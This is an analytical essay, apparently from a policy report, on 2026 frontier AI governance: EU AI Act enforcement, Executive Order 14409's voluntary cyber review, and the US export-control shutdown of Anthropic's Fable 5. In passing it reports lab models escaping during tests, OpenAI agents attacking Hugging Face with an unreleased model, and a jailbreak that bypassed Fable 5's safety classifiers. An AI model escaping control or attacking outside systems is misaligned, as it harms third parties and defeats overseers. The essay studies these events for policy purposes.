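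In October the Commission sent both companies further requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It had not announced a fine under these rules.

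### Does the Act cover a model under test?

An investigation would have to settle whether the law applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and lawyers disputed the Act's reach in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests.

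The Commission also has good arguments. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption would be especially hard to claim for a model version already on sale in Europe.

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a Code that commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But breaking the Code is not by itself a violation of the Act, and the AI Office had promised to treat signatories leniently until August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face happened before that date, which could give OpenAI another defence. If the companies win on the research exemption, the EU will strictly regulate models on the market but leave a large gap in its rules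 for the tests in which developers first discover what their models can do.

### Complaints about cost and uncertainty

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. They said overlapping and unclear rules were making it harder for European companies to compete. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called the rules confusing the month before and also asked for a pause.

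The complaint about timing was fair. The Code was due by May 2, 2025, but companies received the final text only 23 days before their duties began. Some uncertainty will also last for years. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code often requires "state of the art" methods, and that standard changes as research advances.

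The best-known cost estimates concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that the Commission's first draft would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of the Centre for European Policy Studies replied that he had applied a compliance cost of 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties would cover only about 5% to 15% of AI systems. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, so neither side's figures include the cost of those rules.

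The safety chapter is most burdensome for small companies just above the threshold. As a rough calculation, suppose that following it takes 30 people who each cost €200,000 a year, or €6 million in total. That is little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs, but it is nearly as much as the computing for a final training run at 10^25 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler put at about $7 million. These small companies also benefit most from a successful rebuttal or the Code's lighter terms.

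### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission responded to the complaints on November 19, 2025, by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. According to Cooley, companies and member states had objected to the pace of implementation, and the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. CMS, another law firm, adds that member states were slow to set up their national authorities.

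The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), it delayed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

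The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which marks any changes the Omnibus made, shows none to the 10^25 threshold or the rest of the classification rules. Enforcement began on August 2 as planned. The case for delay was much weaker for these models because their developers already had a detailed Code and answer to the AI Office, so they did not have to wait for 27 national authorities.

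The Omnibus even increased the AI Office's control over the largest developers. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one company makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, the AI Office supervises both.

### Complaints that the rules are too weak

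Civil society groups thought the Code had already conceded too much to industry. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in 2025 because it thought the text neglected the danger to reliable information. The final version requires developers always to assess the four main risks but gives them more freedom to decide whether a threat to privacy or free expression counts as systemic. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, said the Code had been weakened and objected that regulators might see important safety information only after a model's release. The Code allows this because the AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report at once.

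The drafters had some reason to narrow the compulsory list of risks. Tests for help with biological weapons are imperfect, but evaluators know what they are looking for, while one model's effect on public debate is much harder to measure. It is harder to justify letting developers submit their report three weeks after a model's release. By then millions of people could have used the model, and if its developer has published the weights, no regulator can recall them.

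By November 2026 the critics were more concerned with enforcement. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to use all of the Act's powers, including fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. With 36 evaluators, the AI Office cannot repeat every company's tests, but it can rerun a few of the most important ones without warning, which would give companies a reason to report all their results honestly.

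## Executive Order 14409

While the European Union was preparing to enforce binding duties, the Trump administration still opposed them. It had ended Biden's reporting scheme and was trying to stop states from regulating AI development. On June 2, 2026, President Trump nevertheless signed Executive Order 14409, which invites but does not require developers to show the government their models most capable of hacking before giving outside partners access.

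### Why the administration acted

The immediate cause of the order was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April but withheld it from the public because attackers could use its ability to find unknown software flaws. Only selected organisations, such as large technology companies and banks, could use it. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk.

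Anthropic's caution left the government with two problems. A private company was deciding which banks and utilities could be first to use the model to check their own systems. Its rivals were also close behind, so its restraint would not protect anyone for long. Later in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI was offering a cyber model to American agencies and to the intelligence services of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

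The government also wanted to use these models itself. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already testing Mythos, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum that told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Early access under the order therefore gives officials advance warning of a model's dangers and a first chance to use it.

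### The signing cancelled in May

Some officials had publicly compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. By May 8 the White House had retreated from this idea. Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft would not require government approval but offered the government up to 90 days with a model. Mitchell (2026) added in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft put off deciding what to do if officials found a model dangerous.

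Trump planned to sign the draft on May 21 in front of technology executives, but cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand. Over the previous day he had spoken to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser until March and remained influential. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. The industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026).

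Less than two weeks later, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely. Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cited a source who said Sacks had secured a shorter review and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. But the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. LaCasse found the signed order almost identical to that draft, except for one significant change that cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

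That cut matters to a developer because its competitors keep improving while its model waits. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February for the length of cyber tasks, the frontier moves during a review by a factor of:

30 days: 2^(1 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.16

90 days: 2^(3 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.56

After 90 days the best rival models could handle tasks about 56% longer than before, compared with 16% after 30 days. Thirty days is enough for the government to run its existing tests, since even AISI's hardest simulated network took GPT-6 Astra less than two days in a typical run. But thirty days leaves little time to design new tests if a model shows an unexpected ability.

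### What section 3 says

The Federal Register published the order's official text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to complete two tasks.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which it becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the threshold is based on capabilities, it does not exclude a dangerous model for being small, as a compute threshold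 could. However, developers cannot work out beforehand whether their models will meet the threshold.

Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect the company's secrets and guard against insider theft. It can work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

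Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to a model's release to the partners, which can be much earlier than its public release. Several news reports described the period as running up to public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in early April. If the order had applied and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have had the model in early March. The public got Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, in June.

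Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Lawfare notes that the drafters added this disclaimer because they expected people to call the scheme back-door licensing. The disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thought officials had mishandled its model would have to sue under another law.

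### The clearinghouse

Section 2 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry. The clearinghouse is meant to keep groups from repeating each other's searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to patch first. It becomes more useful as models find flaws faster than people can fix them.

A technology industry source told Axios in May that it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had in this area, since CISA and NIST normally do such work. The Treasury may have been given the role partly because of its links with banks, which were among the first organisations to worry about Mythos. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warned that a central store of sensitive information about models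 and cyber threats would attract hackers.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model that is good at hacking. It wants to give the model to 20 banks and security firms on October 1 and to the public on December 1. If it cooperated fully, the process would run like this:

| Date | What happens | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | The company asks whether its model is likely to qualify | Yes, it has no duty to ask |
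| Mid-August | Officials run the classified tests on an early version | Yes, it can refuse access |
| Late August | The NSA's director designates the model | No, but designation creates no duty |
| September 1 | The government's 30 days of access begin | Yes, or it can offer fewer days |
| September | The company and officials choose the 20 partners | Yes, it can choose them alone |
| October 1 | The partners receive the model | Yes, it can delay or cancel |
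| December 1 | The company releases the model to the public | Yes, and it needs no permission under the order |

The developer can therefore leave at any stage, and the designation is the only decision it cannot refuse. The order does not say that the director needs a developer's request to designate a model, but testing an unreleased model is hard without the developer's help.

The signed text also leaves open the question Mitchell raised about the draft. If the September tests showed that the model could break into power stations, officials could ask the company to wait or strengthen its safeguards, but under the order the company could refuse. The government would then have to rely on another law or on political pressure.

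### A framework that nobody published

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been complete by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The administration did not intend to publish it.

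*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed at the meeting. A covered model must be closed-source, state-of-the-art, and a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it.

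In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) took the last condition to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of the model. This could slow the company's final safety work as well as its commercial work. It would also reduce the risk from internal use of unreleased models, which may go on for months and which many earlier proposals did not cover. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face with the help of an unreleased model that the company was using internally.

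It was unclear in August whether the programme had started. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", but did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) concluded that his remarks did not show the programme was fully operational.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy's lawsuit has not forced its release. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that the order still had no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

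### Models outside the review

According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. The order's tests do not cover biological risks, so CAISI's voluntary agreements are the main federal check on those risks before a model's release.

Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described little appetite for regulating the industry, which it said put the administration at odds with most Americans. The White House defended the narrow scope on the day of the signing, saying "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because that would chill free speech and innovation. Starting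 with cyberattacks is also easy to justify as proportionate, because they are the danger best supported by evidence.

The exclusion of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is harder to justify. The strongest of them come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit their models anyway. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that". American agencies can also download and test an open model on the day it appears, as CAISI has done with Chinese models.

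This reasoning does not cover an open model from an American company. A review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one because nobody can recall published weights. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

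Some open-source developers did not welcome their exemption, telling Nolan that customers might prefer closed models if these seemed to have government approval. Developers of closed models had the opposite complaint. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said in TechCentral.ie that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. He wanted a predictable process set by statute.

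### Secret tests and secret rules

The case for secret tests is strong. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data and stops a developer from tuning a model to score just below a published threshold.

The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, so it does not require the government to hide the rules of the process. The White House accepted that the framework is unclassified, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In Forlini (2026), *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release it publicly "baffling".

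In September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They included the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and R Street. The letter accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework. But it argued that the public should still know the review's standards, requirements and structure, and that Congress needed this information to write a law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

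The letter also warned that secrecy favours the largest companies, which know what the government expects and can plan for it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the August briefings, although Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended. The administration can reply that a company far from the frontier has no covered model and needs no briefing. But a small company may have a model that is close to the frontier only in hacking, and it would have to approach the government before learning what the review involves.

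A summary could give the definitions, review steps, access conditions and criteria for trusted partners without disclosing any tests. It would help smaller developers and do very little harm to national security.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The NSA helps set the threshold, and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objected that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but called the director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". He feared the government could "weaponize" this discretion against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

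The agency's defenders can point to its knowledge of real attacks and to the other officials its director must consult. An unfair designation also does little direct harm, because it leads only to a request that the company can refuse. Officials have more room for favouritism when they choose trusted partners. A bank or security firm with early access can fix its systems before competitors know what to look for, and outsiders cannot tell why officials chose one firm over another.

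The Federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, with cleared officials still making the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking. The Federation also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, a simpler measure that would directly address favouritism.

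Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would go further. The bill would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, and she told Nolan that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian agency would be easier for Congress and the public to question, but it would still need the NSA's help to judge whether a model could carry out a serious attack.

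### Can a company really refuse?

Free-market critics doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. Adam Thierer of R Street called it a "de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. On the other side of the debate, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that section 3 lays the groundwork for a workable mandatory system while disclaiming any intention to create one.

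The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave the critics some evidence within a month. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and did not want the arrangement to become a long-term solution (The National, 2026). According to teiss, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers."

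A source cited by Tom's Hardware said that Washington had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models about two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might harm it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported in early July that the company had received a "green light" for wide release after tests by CAISI. A company that waits for a green light is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, except that no statute sets how long officials may take or how the company can appeal.

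Supporters of the order can answer that this happened before the framework existed. OpenAI said it wanted the framework to provide "a repeatable process for future model releases". A review with a 30-day limit and agreed conditions is less arbitrary than a telephone call from a cabinet secretary. The delay to GPT-5.6 also lasted only about two weeks. The framework would restrain officials better if it were public, because outsiders could see when officials asked for more than it allows.

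### Discoveries made before release

The order does not cover dangerous discoveries that a developer makes before release. A company testing an unreleased model might, for example, find a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If the company told the government before the public, officials would have time to warn the operators of the networks most at risk, but the order does not require it to tell anyone.

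Neither of the order's main tools fits such a case well. The 30-day period runs back from when partners receive a model, which may be months away. The clearinghouse can coordinate patches for faulty software, but replacing a weak algorithm means changing every system that uses it, which can take years. A duty to report such a discovery within a few days would add almost no burden for a company that already planned to tell the government, and it would also bind one that preferred to stay silent.

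## The export-control order against Anthropic's models

Executive Order 14409 ruled out any licensing requirement in its voluntary review of frontier models. On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that this was the first time the US government had stepped in explicitly to limit the release of a frontier model.

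### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses classifiers (smaller AI systems) to block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations, for finding and fixing software flaws.

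Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

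Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access the models. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off Americans as well.

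### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he did not set out the facts behind this fear, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a fuller account the next day. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak or to withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

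Officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's finding may have triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

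In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. Anthropic thought that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would in effect stop all new releases.

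Anthropic later repeated Amazon's work on other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

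These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They do not rule out that someone could have extended the technique to harder targets, where Fable 5's extra ability would matter. That possibility was a good reason to investigate quickly, but officials published no technical evidence for it while the order was in force.

### How an "is informed" letter works

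American export law covers technology as well as physical goods. Companies normally check the Commerce Department's published list of controlled items to see whether a sale needs a licence. The department can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain transactions require a licence, effective immediately. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that these letters avoid the public comment period for a new rule, and that the department had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

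Export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Sharing controlled designs with an Indian engineer in California, for example, counts as an export to India.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second provision before.

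### Is using a model an export?

Someone who uses a hosted model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, but the model's weights never leave those computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to control remote access.

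The government could answer that repeated use of a model gives away part of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies distil its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument strained, because the regulations do not apply this reasoning to a similar case. Giving a foreign national in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

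Rozenshtein suggests a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore be an export. But this argument covers only some answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, the government would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

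The order's worldwide reach is also hard to defend. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, and the department had never used it to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A court might also consider whether the order restricted speech, since earlier rulings had protected published computer code.

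The department's authority is therefore strongest over the weights, plausible over users connected to military intelligence in the listed countries, and weak over ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian accountant who asks Fable 5 to draft a letter. No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order cancelled but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

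### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks were deadlocked. The press reported that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's were included. Fable 5 stayed offline, and foreign partners still had no access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

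Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to restore its other partners' access to Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three promises Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

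Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The law firm had represented Legion, so it was not neutral, but the letter it quotes does leave the decision almost entirely to the department.

Anthropic also added a new classifier to its safeguards. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this accurately describes the testers' view of the old safeguards, it weakens the case for the original order.

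Anthropic has since released successors to both models. Anthropic's *Newsroom* lists them as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Could the order reduce the danger?

A proportionate measure must first be able to advance a legitimate aim. Keeping powerful hacking tools from hostile intelligence services is clearly a legitimate aim, and taking a model offline advances it because nobody can then misuse the model. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the danger was what else Fable 5 might do once its safeguards failed, so it did not matter that weaker models could match Amazon's examples.

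The order was less suited to this aim than the shutdown makes it seem. Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, and a spy willing to evade that block could also lie about nationality. The ban on foreigners would have had little effect if Anthropic had just asked users to state their citizenship. It stopped misuse only because the company turned the models off for everyone.

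Amazon's finding also had little to do with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners. The government's concern with that model was who those partners were, and requiring a licence for each new foreign partner would have addressed it directly.

### Were narrower measures available?

The government says it tried a milder measure first by asking Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that senior officials called the controls a last resort. If Amodei refused both options, as Sacks says, the request had failed and officials needed some power to compel compliance.

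That justifies a binding order but not one this broad. Lutnick could have limited it to the countries named in the regulation, or immediately exempted Anthropic's staff and the partners defending critical infrastructure, as he exempted American partners two weeks later. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees could have excluded some researchers needed to fix the problem.

Officials could also have set a deadline of a few days for a fix and required stricter filters in the meantime. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Sending every request about software security to that model would have inconvenienced programmers somewhat but left Fable 5 available for everything else. The government might reply that it could not trust filters that had just failed, an objection that has some force for the first day or two,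 before anyone had examined the report properly, but gets weaker with each further day of testing.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked about these choices in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know when officials had first raised their concerns, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology. If the government had considered narrower measures, it should have been able to answer most of these questions easily.

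### Did the benefit justify the harm?

A temporary shutdown can be reversed, while the damage from a successful attack on a bank or power station may be permanent. This is a strong argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but its strength depends on how long the shutdown lasts.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 18 days cost Anthropic, its customers and software defenders $500 million in total, and that the feared attack would have done $100 billion in damage. The order would have been worth its cost if it removed at least this much risk:

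$500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.5%, or one chance in 200

At the same daily rate, a two-day pause would cost about $56 million. It would break even if it reduced the chance of an attack by about 0.06 percentage points, or one in 1,800. Only this marginal risk counts for either pause, because an attacker could still use other models. A weekend's pause in response to Amazon's warning is therefore much easier to defend than the full 18 days, most of which came after Anthropic had begun explaining its findings to officials in person.

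The order did limited harm to ordinary customers, because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days and Anthropic's other models kept working. But Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive.

The harm to defenders was more serious because it worked against the order's purpose. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software lost access to it for two weeks or more, while criminals could still use other tools. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On the public evidence, the order was too broad from the start and lasted too long. Secret intelligence about a planned attack could change that judgement, but officials did not say they had any.

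### Critics who agreed on little else

Opponents of regulation saw the order as a licensing system that nobody had voted for. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that such restrictions would leave America behind, since criminals do not care about export rules. The technology analyst David Linthicum warned in Fortune (2026) of a "chilling effect" on research, because developers could lose billions in revenue to a similar order.

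Many people who want stronger regulation were also unhappy. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, wrote that the White House "absolutely needs" the ability to have a model taken offline for good reason, and should get some deference in an emergency. He also thought Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when asked, but he concluded there had been no real jailbreak.

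Some critics suspected that the government issued the export order out of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's label was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

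Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. The ruling concerned another department's decision, so it does not prove why Lutnick acted, but it does make it reasonable to suspect a connection. Publishing criteria that applied to every developer would have been the best way to address that suspicion.

Some European lawmakers described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to become less dependent on American models.

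### Emergency powers without an ordinary procedure

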